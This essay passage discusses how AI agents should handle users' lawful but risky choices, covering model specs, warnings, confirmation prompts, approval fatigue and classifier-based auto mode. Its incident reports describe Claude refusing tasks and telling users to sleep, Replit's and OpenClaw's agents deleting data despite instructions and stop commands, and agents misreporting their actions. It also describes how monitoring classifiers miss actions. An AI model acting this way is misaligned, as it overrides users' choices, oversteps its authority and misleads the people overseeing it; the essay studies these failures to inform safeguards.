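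Other large developers have published less about who has the final word when an agent thinks a user's lawful choice is a mistake. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app mainly cover content the app should not produce, and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard sets requirements for the company's own product teams. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models restricts what people may do with them. xAI has published system prompts for its Grok chatbot, which are standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. None of these documents clearly settles the question.

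### Rules or judgement

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company wants its models to follow instructions even when some people would dislike the result. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

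That argument concerns the good of society, but it also seems to apply to an agent that blocks the trade to protect one user's savings. If a company's models obeyed only the orders it considered prudent, the company would in effect be setting an investment policy for everyone who used them.

OpenAI gives another reason, closer to Mill's. A model usually sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation, her intentions, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. Explicit rules replace many guesses with one decision that people can read and criticise. OpenAI doubts that more intelligent models will remove the need for such rules, because intelligence alone does not determine how to weigh one value against another.

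But OpenAI can't entirely avoid judging what is good for people. Someone there decided that the sleepless traveller should not see flight prices, and that a person asking about one stock should hear about index funds. A defender can reply that OpenAI makes few such judgements and publishes them. This is a good reply, but it gives up the idea that deference is neutral and relies instead on the difference between a company that makes a few paternalistic choices in public and a model that makes many of them in private conversations.

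Anthropic relies more on the model's own judgement. It accepts that rules are more predictable and easier to check, but argues that they can't anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It also worries about what a model learns from a bad rule. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might come to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person.

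The same could happen with investments. A rule requiring a warning before every concentrated purchase would make the agent recite risks to professional traders who know them better than it does. An agent using judgement could warn only novices, but it would have to work out who was a novice, and it could infer very little about that from a one-line order.

Judgement also makes the agent harder to predict. The user can expect an agent under OpenAI's clauses not to refuse an order merely because the price may fall, but under Anthropic's she knows only that it probably won't. Someone relying on an agent in a fast market may care about that difference. Anthropic also recognises the danger that all copies of a model will make the same mistake.

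Anthropic and OpenAI differ in emphasis. Anthropic also has some firm rules, mostly against helping to cause catastrophes, and OpenAI expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on their dispositions, such as keeping to an agreed scope and reasoning well about human values in context.

### Objections to the documents

OpenAI models its systems on a conscientious employee, and Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical and effective professional would do in its place. But a professional who abuses her discretion may face a complaint, a lawsuit or the loss of her licence, while software, as Desai and Riedl pointed out, has nothing of its own to lose. Critics can therefore object that the developers give their systems a professional's discretion without the penalties for abusing it.

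This objection matters less for warnings than for refusals. Nobody needs a licence to tell an employer that a plan looks risky and then carry it out, and for most lawful choices the documents give an agent no more discretion than that. But a user whose agent wrongly refuses her order has no quick way to appeal. OpenAI collects feedback through forms, for example, but submitting one won't get a refused stock trade made before the price changes.

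Some of the rules are also vague. Under OpenAI's sensible test for a good rule, a reader should be able to write a reply to a realistic request that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. OpenAI's own clauses pass this test for the secret $4,000 purchase but not for the confirmation prompt, where one reader could defend trading immediately and another could defend pausing. Anthropic's "generally err on the side of autonomy" would also fail, at least for the retired user.

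OpenAI answers that rules work like a written constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases because nobody can foresee them all. That is fair, but it is also a reason to publish more rulings. One example of a lawful, irreversible purchase that the user had specified exactly would show developers whether the agent should pause.

Users also have to trust that the published rules are the real ones. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier edition, complained that publishing the full rules is almost useless unless the company commits to continuing, since it could later keep the true version secret without breaking any promise. The reader wanted the same openness about models that a company uses only internally.

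The October 2025 edition partly addresses this. OpenAI promises to be transparent with users of its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, though it warns that the public version may not include every detail. It encourages outside developers to do the same but does not require it. A customer using a broker's own agent might therefore never see the instructions that determine whether the agent will place her order.

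OpenAI notes that its document describes only the model, and that the whole product also includes monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. Even if the rules for the model were complete, these other layers could still stop a trade that the model would place.

### From published rules to behaviour

OpenAI usually writes its rules to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models, so it expects those models not to match the rules fully. It also gives other reasons why a model may break a rule. Training can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation that millions of users will create. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in an unfamiliar case. For example, an agent that learned to accept a user's final decision about the wording of an email might still refuse to accept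 her decision about her savings.

In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of representative examples. The tests help the company find where its models depart from the rules and whether they interpret the rules as it intended. OpenAI compared successive models section by section and believes the results reflect real and broad improvements, though it says a small part of the apparent progress comes from judging older models by newer policies.

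This is useful evidence that OpenAI's models have moved towards its rules in general, although OpenAI wrote the rules, built the models and designed the tests. It is much weaker evidence about the right to decide, because a score for a whole section can rise while behaviour under one clause gets worse, and a few examples can't show how often agents obstruct lawful orders in real accounts. A more direct test would give an agent a lawful but risky order, let it object once, have the user repeat the order, and record whether the agent then carries it out in full. Varying only the amount at stake would show whether the agent's respect for the user's decision depends on the size of the possible loss.

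## Warning once and then doing as asked

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow an agent to voice a concern about the $40,000 cryptocurrency order but, with few exceptions, expect the agent to place the order if the user still wants it. An agent can get this warn-then-comply approach wrong by warning about the wrong things, at the wrong time, or more than once.

### What should trigger a warning

A warning is worth giving when the agent knows something about the order that the user may not know and would probably want to know. A larger order raises the possible loss, but size alone doesn't justify a warning, since she typed the amount herself. If she writes that she knows the coin has few buyers, she doesn't need a warning about that either.

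Models already give stronger warnings when the risk is higher. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, presented twelve investments to seven models. They gave almost no warnings about index funds, moderate ones about products such as a peer-to-peer lending platform, and strong ones about frauds. But for the middle group, Claude's warnings averaged 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 5 and Gemini's averaged 1.9, so the warning a user gets about a risky but legal investment may depend on which model she uses.

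Models also raise some risks almost automatically. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, AI answers to people's questions about money mentioned liquidity (how easily an investment can be turned into cash) 83% of the time, although only 6% of users had brought it up. This suggests that the models were responding more to the topic than to the person, though they weren't necessarily being too cautious, because people who have never thought about liquidity won't ask about it.

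The user's answers to a risk questionnaire are already weak evidence of what she wants, and they may also change over time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) cites an American panel in which 41% of households answered a risk-tolerance question differently two years later. In the paper's scripted test, one clarifying question cut the swing in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9 on average when the client then corrected the answer that had caused it. An agent whose records describe this user as cautious should therefore ask whether she still is before telling her that the coin doesn't suit her.

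### A good warning and a bad one

A useful warning names the specific risk, its likely size, whether the user can undo the action, and an alternative. For the cryptocurrency order, it might read as follows (the figures are invented):

> Only about $60,000 of this coin changed hands yesterday. If you had to sell $40,000 of it in a hurry, you might get $5,000 to $10,000 less than the quoted price. I can't reverse the purchase, and selling your index funds may mean a tax bill. I could instead buy the coin in smaller amounts over a week. Shall I place the full order now?

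A bad warning might read:

> Cryptocurrency is extremely dangerous and you could lose everything. I'm concerned that you are acting on excitement and not thinking about your future. Responsible investors diversify. Please consult a licensed financial adviser before making any investment decision. Are you absolutely sure you want to do this?

The bad warning contains no facts about this particular coin. In it, the agent mentions the worst outcome without saying how likely it is, and guesses at the user's state of mind from a one-line order. The agent then closes with a question that only invites her to doubt herself, instead of asking what she wants done, as it does in the good warning.

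The good warning also describes the trade without telling her what to do. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a study of an AI system that helps people explore content, likewise recommends that the system tell users "Your feed is 70% food" rather than "You should diversify", and change nothing until they choose an option.

There is some evidence that specific warnings work better than general ones. The Irish Times' *Crypto investors need more detailed warnings about risks involved* (2025) describes a Central Bank of Ireland experiment with promotions for crypto assets and ordinary stocks. People who saw more specific, detailed warnings considered the risky investments noticeably riskier. These warnings didn't come from an AI system, though, and someone who sees more risk may still buy.

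The agent also has to judge how much to explain. Ross, So and Lo (2026) found in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* that when an AI's explanation was too basic for people, they found it less credible and it did much less to correct their misconceptions. A professional trader would want the figure for yesterday's trading but not an explanation of why it matters.

### Timing, answers and second warnings

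Like a question, a warning should come before the agent sells the index funds, but only after the user has worked out what she wants and sent a complete order. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a study of an AI helper for a game, players rarely objected to the help itself, but four of the ten complained that the helper interrupted them. One said that it commented on every change before the player had finished making changes.

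It then needs to know what counts as an answer.

| Her reply | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| "Yes", or "I know, just do it" | Place the full order. |
| "Buy half" | Buy $20,000 of the coin, since this is a new order. |
| "How long would it take to sell?" | Answer, then wait for her decision. |
| "Fine, I can get a refund if it drops" | Explain that there are no refunds, then ask again. |
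| No reply | Leave the funds where they are. |

An irritated "yes" counts as much as a polite one, and the user shouldn't have to give reasons. An agent that demanded a good reason would make itself the judge of her decision. The plain question at the end of the warning also makes her answer easier to interpret. "OK" clearly answers "Shall I place the full order now?", but in reply to a paragraph of concerns alone, it could mean that she will think about it.

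The user's reply about a refund justifies a second warning because it shows that she has misunderstood something important. New facts can also justify one, for example if the exchange suspends withdrawals while she is deciding, but the agent's continued disagreement does not.

In Powdthavee's experiment, GPT-4o mini's warnings about frauds weakened by 2.3 points on the five-point scale when an investor pushed back, for example by expressing enthusiasm or claiming to have done the research. Claude's and Gemini's warnings became slightly stronger. Standing firm is right when the investment is a fraud. When it is a lawful gamble, the agent should place the order, without withdrawing a warning that is still true or repeating it more forcefully because the user disagreed.

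### Why defenders think this respects autonomy

The case for warn-then-comply is that a user can't weigh a fact she doesn't have. The agent supplies the fact, and she decides how much it matters. If she still wants the coin, her choice is better informed and remains her own. She can also examine and reject the warning, unlike a nudge that works by bypassing her reasoning.

Many people seem to favor warning someone about a mistake over taking the choice away. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) asked Americans whether they would intervene when someone who was mistaken about the options was about to choose against their own preferences. A large majority were willing to inform the person, but only a minority were willing to remove the choice.

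Mihale-Wilson (2025) examined a similar question about AI in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, presented at ICIS 2025, an information systems conference. Her field study used 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios to examine whether people recognise when an AI assistant oversteps, and how they respond when it takes more or less initiative. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, even though they did not always see those actions as reducing their autonomy.

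By "soft" she seems to mean mild, since she contrasts it with acting fully autonomously. Her results therefore suggest that people would rather get a warning than have an agent buy $4,000 of the coin on its own. They are weaker evidence about how people would react to a warning on a $40,000 trade, because people may resent a reminder about their savings even if they tolerate one about something trivial. In a companion study of 272 people, *From Whether to How Much*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) found that participants most often chose to delegate a task partially. Warn-then-comply is a form of partial delegation, since the agent does the work and the user keeps the decision.

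If people don't always notice a loss of autonomy, their failure to complain is poor evidence that an agent has respected it. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit*, an experiment in which 137 people shopped with an AI budget app, is based on the same concern that people can't resist restrictions they don't notice. When an agent gives a warning, users can at least see that it is trying to influence their choice.

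### Whether warnings change decisions

AI advice can change financial choices. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Each fund was cheaper on one of two fees, but one was always cheaper overall (University of Bayreuth, 2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The effect was no smaller when people learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. A misleading warning could therefore do at least as much harm as an accurate one does good.

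People usually follow such advice only part of the way. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed them an AI recommendation. 81% changed their portfolios, and those who moved towards the recommendation typically made about half the suggested change. If the cryptocurrency buyer were advised to spend only $4,000 and responded as they did, she would spend about $22,000. But the employees had chosen their first portfolios only moments earlier, so they were probably less attached to them than she is to her plan.

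Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference in that experiment. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system justified badly. An agent should give its reasons anyway, because without them the user can only defer to its opinion or ignore it.

Agreeable chatbots can still make people reconsider. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on tasks such as dividing up a portfolio, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot favoured arguments for what they already wanted to do, but talking to it moved them away from their initial leanings on average and made them somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the replies outweighed the flattery.

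Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied decisions about how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity. People rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donations did not differ significantly between people with an AI adviser, a human adviser or none. The AI advisers never openly challenged anyone's plan, so the experiment can't show what happens when one does.

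Direct evidence about warnings is more limited. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot, some of them with a banner warning about it. The more explicit banners slightly reduced trust but had little effect on how far people followed the advice. However, the banners warned about the chatbot rather than a particular risk in what the person planned to do. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a participant who asked a chatbot for a day-by-day trading plan after warnings about its stock tips. This single case does not prove that the warnings failed, because the participant may have understood them and decided to go ahead. Judging warnings only by how many orders they stop would tempt developers to make them frightening.

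Cautious health advice may also have downsides. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a trial in which people judged how urgently cases needed medical care. With ChatGPT, their overall accuracy stayed at about 54%, but the share of cases they correctly recognised as safe to treat at home fell from 16% to 8%. A dedicated symptom-checking app raised that share from 13% to 37%.

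*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. About 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice, and they were about as likely to follow it when the stakes were high. They were no better off in the long run than people who had talked to a chatbot about their hobbies.

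### When a warning becomes a lecture

Critics object that agents moralise. A warning such as "Responsible investors diversify" implies that the user is irresponsible and gives her no information about the coin. It may also put her off using the agent. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) attributes some people's dislike of unrequested AI help to a threat to their self-image. A developer can avoid most of this by having the agent discuss the trade rather than her character.

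A subtler version of the objection is that even a factual warning reflects someone's values. The good warning above mentions what the user could lose on the coin, but not that keeping the index funds might mean another ten years in a job she hates. An agent that always mentions the risks of acting but never those of staying put is recommending caution without admitting it. The best remedy is to select facts based on any goals she has stated and, when she asks, to argue for the trade as readily as against it.

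Repeating a warning adds pressure but no information. If the user drops her plan after the third warning, the agent can't tell whether it has persuaded her or worn her down. Exaggerating the risk might prevent more losses, but only by giving her a false belief, so her decision would no longer be informed. Both also make her less likely to read the next warning.

Other warnings mainly protect the company. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes that AI systems often attach the same disclaimers to their answers whatever the topic or risk, and that people learn to treat them as background text. A simple test is whether the user would know less about her order without the warning. She would know less without the sentence about yesterday's trading, but not without the advice to consult a licensed adviser.

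A user who would have wanted to know that the coin was hard to sell can still reasonably feel let down by an agent that knew and said nothing. Vague advice can fail people too. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' answers with popular human replies to 11,565 posts asking for relationship advice. On posts about abuse or threats to safety where the human commenters largely agreed, the models recognised many of the same problems but recommended leaving about half as often as the commenters did. The commenters had heard only one side and may sometimes have been too quick to say "leave". Still, someone in danger may need to be told so plainly, and she remains free to stay.

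Users also differ in how much they want to hear. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), 30 people compared agents that did equally good work, and in 88% of comparisons they preferred the one that intervened as much as they had asked it to. A user who trades volatile coins every day should be able to tell her agent to stop mentioning volatility but to keep warning her about coins that are hard to sell.

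### Users whom Claude told to go to bed

In 2026 many users complained about a different kind of unrequested concern. Brodsky (2026), in *Don't trust your AI bot!*, wrote that Claude refused to finish a task, said she was too physically and emotionally depleted, and told her to drink some water and sleep. It kept refusing for days, apparently treating them as the same day, until she explained that she had rested. This is one person's account, and a refusal goes well beyond a warning.

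*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) found that hundreds of other people had described milder remarks of this kind on Reddit. Claude told one user to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight", and another said that it often did so at 8:30 in the morning. Some people found the remarks thoughtful and others found them annoying. These are anecdotes too, and we can't tell from them how often Claude behaved this way, since people rarely post about conversations in which nothing odd happened.

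Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, confirmed the behaviour. In a post that Exame's *O Claude manda você dormir* (2026) dates to 11 May, he called it "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. According to IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026), he added that the remarks were very useful when right but sometimes too "coddling". He did not explain the cause. Experts who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested that Claude might be repeating phrases from its training data, following hidden instructions, or winding up a conversation that had grown too long for it to process.

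These remarks were poor warnings. An agent may know more than its user about a coin, but the user knows far better whether she is tired, and Claude often didn't know what time it was. It also repeated the remarks without adding any facts. A remark about tiredness is easier to defend when it concerns a particular risk in the task. If a user says she can barely keep her eyes open and asks the agent to delete her only backup, the agent could point out that the deletion is permanent and offer to do it in the morning. If she says she wants it done now, the agent should delete the backup and not mention sleep again.

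## Confirmation prompts and the cost of interruption

After warning the user about the $40,000 order, the agent should wait for her answer, but the model may not. With a confirmation prompt, the software around the model enforces the wait by blocking a specific action until the user approves it.

### How a prompt works

A typical prompt involves five steps:

1. The model proposes an action by writing a tool call, such as an order to sell $40,000 of an index fund.
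2. The surrounding software holds the call and checks it against a list of rules, or passes it to a classifier, a second model that judges whether the action is consequential.
3. If it is, execution stops and the user sees the proposed action.
4. She approves it, edits it (to $20,000, say) or rejects it.
5. The software carries out what she approved, or tells the model that she said no.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, long asked for permission by default. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it could read files freely but needed approval to change them or run most commands. A few harmless commands, such as one that displays a file, were exempt.

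A software rule that holds every trade does not depend on the model, so it works even if the model has lost the user's instruction to "ask me before you trade". The limits that Desai and Riedl want built into sellers' systems are also independent of the model.

### Whose mistake the prompt could catch

An agent that asks the user which index fund she meant is checking that it understood her, but if it asks "Are you sure you want this much of your savings in one coin?", it is questioning her choice. Only the second question raises the issue of paternalism, because it would still make sense if the agent were certain to do exactly what she had asked.

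A prompt that only displays the order can catch mistakes by the agent or the user, such as the agent choosing the wrong fund or the user typing an extra zero. But if the prompt appears only for trades the developer considers foolish, the developer is second-guessing the user's choice, even when the wording is neutral.

A safeguard meant to restrain an agent can easily block what its user wants. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions the user has not authorised. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for, because it had no access to their requests.

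### A database and an inbox

The best argument for confirmation prompts comes from accidents in which agents deleted things their users wanted to keep. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin posted screenshots in which, SFist (2025) reports, the agent wrote that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

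In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave a similar task to OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox, she explained in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. But her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more. The compaction dropped her instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails.

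Her screenshot shows that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent continued to run commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

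Asking Lemkin or Yue before deleting anything would not have been paternalistic, since both wanted to keep their data. Both had told their agents to check first, but the agents didn't. These accidents are stronger evidence for confirmation prompts that software enforces than for telling a model to ask.

Two well-known disasters can't show how often agents do this, but Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar incidents and gives examples adapted from it. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In both cases, one question about what the user meant would have settled the matter.

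### What interruptions cost

Anthropic says that confirmation prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At ten seconds each, two hundred decisions would take over half an hour.

Confirmation prompts also wear out the user's attention. Users who see too many start approving them without reading, a habit called approval fatigue. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

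An experiment in the same 2026 article provides better evidence. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of these commands, but after fifty or more prompts they caught about 5%.

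The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Lemkin or Yue and may have checked less carefully. Testers who had already got through fifty prompts may also have been the quickest to click. And Anthropic published the results to support a product change. Even so, a catch rate this low is hard to reconcile with the idea that a prompt guarantees human review.

In the decision model, if the chance of catching a mistake falls from 17% to 5%, the benefit of asking falls by about 70%. So besides interrupting the user, a needless prompt makes the next important one less effective. An agent that asks before every grocery purchase trains its user to approve prompts without reading them, including the one for the $40,000 trade.

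Browser makers had the same problem long before AI agents. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about untrusted connections, but about a third of Firefox's. They clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. People evidently don't ignore every warning, and a warning's subject and design both seem to affect whether they heed it.

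Better agents may make the problem worse, because users have little reason to read confirmation prompts from an agent that is almost always right. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who check automated recommendations come to accept them without scrutiny. The better a system performs, the less prepared they are to take over when it fails.

### Complaints about asking too much and too little

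Mittal, Neville and colleagues compared these two errors in *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026). They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities concerned with AI. They used samples of the posts to develop a list of 23 ways agents fail the people who delegate work to them. A language model then searched all the posts for these failures and found 6,623 instances. In a check against human labels, the model was right about 95% of the time when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures the humans had found.

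Agents took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking in 276 instances (4.2%) and asked unnecessarily in 81 (1.2%). The number of complaints about not asking is probably higher, because a separate category for breaking explicit instructions, with 863 instances, includes agents that ignored a user's request to be asked first. Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the Reddit counts as rates. People are more likely to post about a lost database than about a needless prompt, so the counts don't measure how often either error happens.

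In July and August 2026 they also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read short scenarios about five of the 23 failures, so only 14 to 17 people rated each failure. Unnecessary asking scored 1.93 on a five-point scale of seriousness, one of the lowest ratings. Participants rated failing to ask as more serious and harder to notice. That makes sense, since users see a needless prompt immediately but may not discover that one was missing until they look for a deleted file.

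The ratings suggest that an agent in doubt should ask, but they probably understate the harm of asking, because participants judged one incident at a time. One needless prompt is trivial, but after fifty, a user is less likely to read the next one. Nearly half of the participants were also software engineers, who may tolerate prompts differently from someone managing her savings.

Mittal and colleagues asked participants what they would do differently in the long run. The most common answer across all failures was to change the agent's instructions, but for agents that overstepped their authority, people tended to suggest changing permissions instead. Yue's experience supports that preference, since the agent lost her instruction even though it was clear.

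### Asking less often

Developers can reduce the number of prompts, or make each one more useful, in several ways.

| Remedy | Clearing an inbox | The $40,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about serious steps | Sort messages freely, but ask before deleting them | Compare exchanges freely, but ask before selling the funds |
| Batch | Approve one list of deletions | Approve the sale and the purchase together |
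| Preview | Show how many messages would go, and from whom | Show the fees and the number of coins she would receive |
| Undo | Move messages to a trash folder | Cancel an order that has not yet gone through |
| Automated screening | Block deletions that the request does not cover | Block a larger amount or a different coin |

Asking only about irreversible or expensive steps is the simplest of these. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, requires no check for reading files or for editing them inside the user's project, where she can review the changes with version control, a record of earlier versions. Someone must still decide which steps are serious, and an agent may mistake a shared database for a private test copy. Small steps can also add up. A broker that asks only about trades above $5,000 would make forty trades of $1,000 without asking, so the limit should apply to the total.

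A related approach is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it can work freely but can reach only certain folders and servers. The user sees a prompt when the agent tries to go outside these limits. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced prompts by 84%. But each new capability takes time to configure, and a sandbox doesn't prevent damage inside its limits. It also helps little with the cryptocurrency order, because a trading agent has to be able to trade. Robinhood's separate agent account limits how much money is at risk, but not what the agent buys with it.

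Batching replaces many prompts with one approval of a plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully, though plans may also contain more to object to. With batching, the user gives up control over each step. In 11.5% of the failures in the Reddit data, an agent departed from the expected way of carrying out a task, including cases where it departed from a plan the user had accepted. The user can also miss the one item that matters in a batch, such as a single family photograph among 300 duplicates. Software that holds the agent to the approved list would prevent departures from it, but wouldn't help the user notice the photograph.

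A preview makes approval better informed by showing what would happen. Mittal and colleagues recommend interactive "dry runs" of whole tasks, so that users can correct the agent's interpretation before it acts. A preview takes time to produce and read, and it can go out of date if, for example, a coin's price changes while the user is reading. It can also be wrong if its source is unreliable. Misleading accounts of what agents had done, what tools they had and similar matters made up 17.3% of the reported failures, so the broker's software should build the preview from the actual order, not from the agent's description of it.

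### Undo instead of asking

If the user can easily reverse an action, the agent may not need to ask for confirmation. It can often make an action reversible by archiving emails instead of deleting them, copying a folder before reorganising it, or saving a message as a draft.

The Replit case shows the promise and limits of this approach. The agent told Lemkin he could not reverse the deletion, but The Stack found that Replit's own documentation described a rollback feature covering database changes. Dhaka Stream quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had backups and a "one-click restore". He also called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. An undo button is of little use to someone who doesn't know about it, so the software should offer it directly instead of relying on the agent to mention it.

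Undoing a mistake can also destroy good work. Replit's rollback discarded everything done after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. And the user has to notice the mistake in time. If an agent archives a party invitation and the user finds it a month later, after the party, restoring the email doesn't help.

An undo button can't restore the coin's price or cancel the tax on the index funds, so trades like the $40,000 order still need a prompt or a reliable screen.

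### Letting a classifier check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. In this mode, a classifier does the routine checking. It first makes a fast yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks it again with step-by-step reasoning. If it still flags the action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

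When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported tests in which the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. The system also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the later experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human reviewers caught, but those reviewers were tired. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

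Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm. The comparison makes it more plausible that screening works outside experiments, but doesn't prove it.

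This kind of screening is less paternalistic than it might appear, because the classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, not whether the action is good for her. If a brokerage agent used the same test, a user's clear order for $40,000 of the coin would pass, but an attempt by the agent to buy $60,000 would not. Claude Code has an exception for sending secrets or private code to outsiders, which the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

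### Whether a habitual click is consent

Suppose the user has approved sixty harmless steps this morning, then approves the sixty-first without reading it, and that step sells her index funds. Her click is poor evidence that she wanted the sale, because she didn't know what she was approving. Still, nobody forced her to click, and the broker can reasonably treat the approval as hers.

A defender of such clicks could say that the user has consented more broadly to letting the agent get on with its work. People sign papers from their accountant because they trust the accountant, and they may be right not to spend an hour checking. That seems a fair description of the sixty harmless steps, but her trust in the agent's routine work does not extend to a sale that is nothing like it.

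Anthropic's classifier makes a similar mistake about the scope of consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. For example, a request to tidy up proposed changes to a program doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the program's shared history. Approving one action also doesn't mean the user would approve every similar one.

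Clicking through a confirmation prompt without reading it matters more when the agent proposed the action than when the user did. If the user ordered a sale, she had already consented before the prompt appeared. The prompt may have failed to catch a typing error, but it didn't deprive her of a choice. If the agent proposed the sale, the click is her only consent, and a developer who has shown her sixty pointless prompts can't fairly claim that she made an informed decision on the sixty-first.

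One remedy is to require more than a click, for example by making her type the amount before the sale goes ahead. That is reasonable for a large, irreversible action that the agent suggested. When the sale was her idea and she has already stated the amount, retyping it may still catch a slip, but requiring her to type that she understands the risks makes her justify a decision she has already made.

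## Approval modes chosen in advance as a form of consent

An approval mode is a setting that lets a user decide in advance which of an agent's actions need her approval. A user who asks for confirmation prompts has consented to them, and one who turns them off has agreed to let the agent act without asking. How far that consent extends depends on what she knew when she chose the mode, which may have been weeks before the agent did anything important.

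### What runs without asking

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code.

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, changing files and common file commands within the project |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the classifier approves, but no edits until she accepts a plan |
| Auto | Everything that the classifier doesn't block |
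| Don't ask | Reading and actions she approved in advance (the software refuses the rest) |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no safety checks |

Some rules apply in every mode. Claude Code blocks any action on the user's "deny" list and doesn't automatically approve actions on her "ask" list. Her employer can require approval for particular connected services. Claude Code also has special checks for commands that would delete a critical folder, such as her home folder, or the whole disk.

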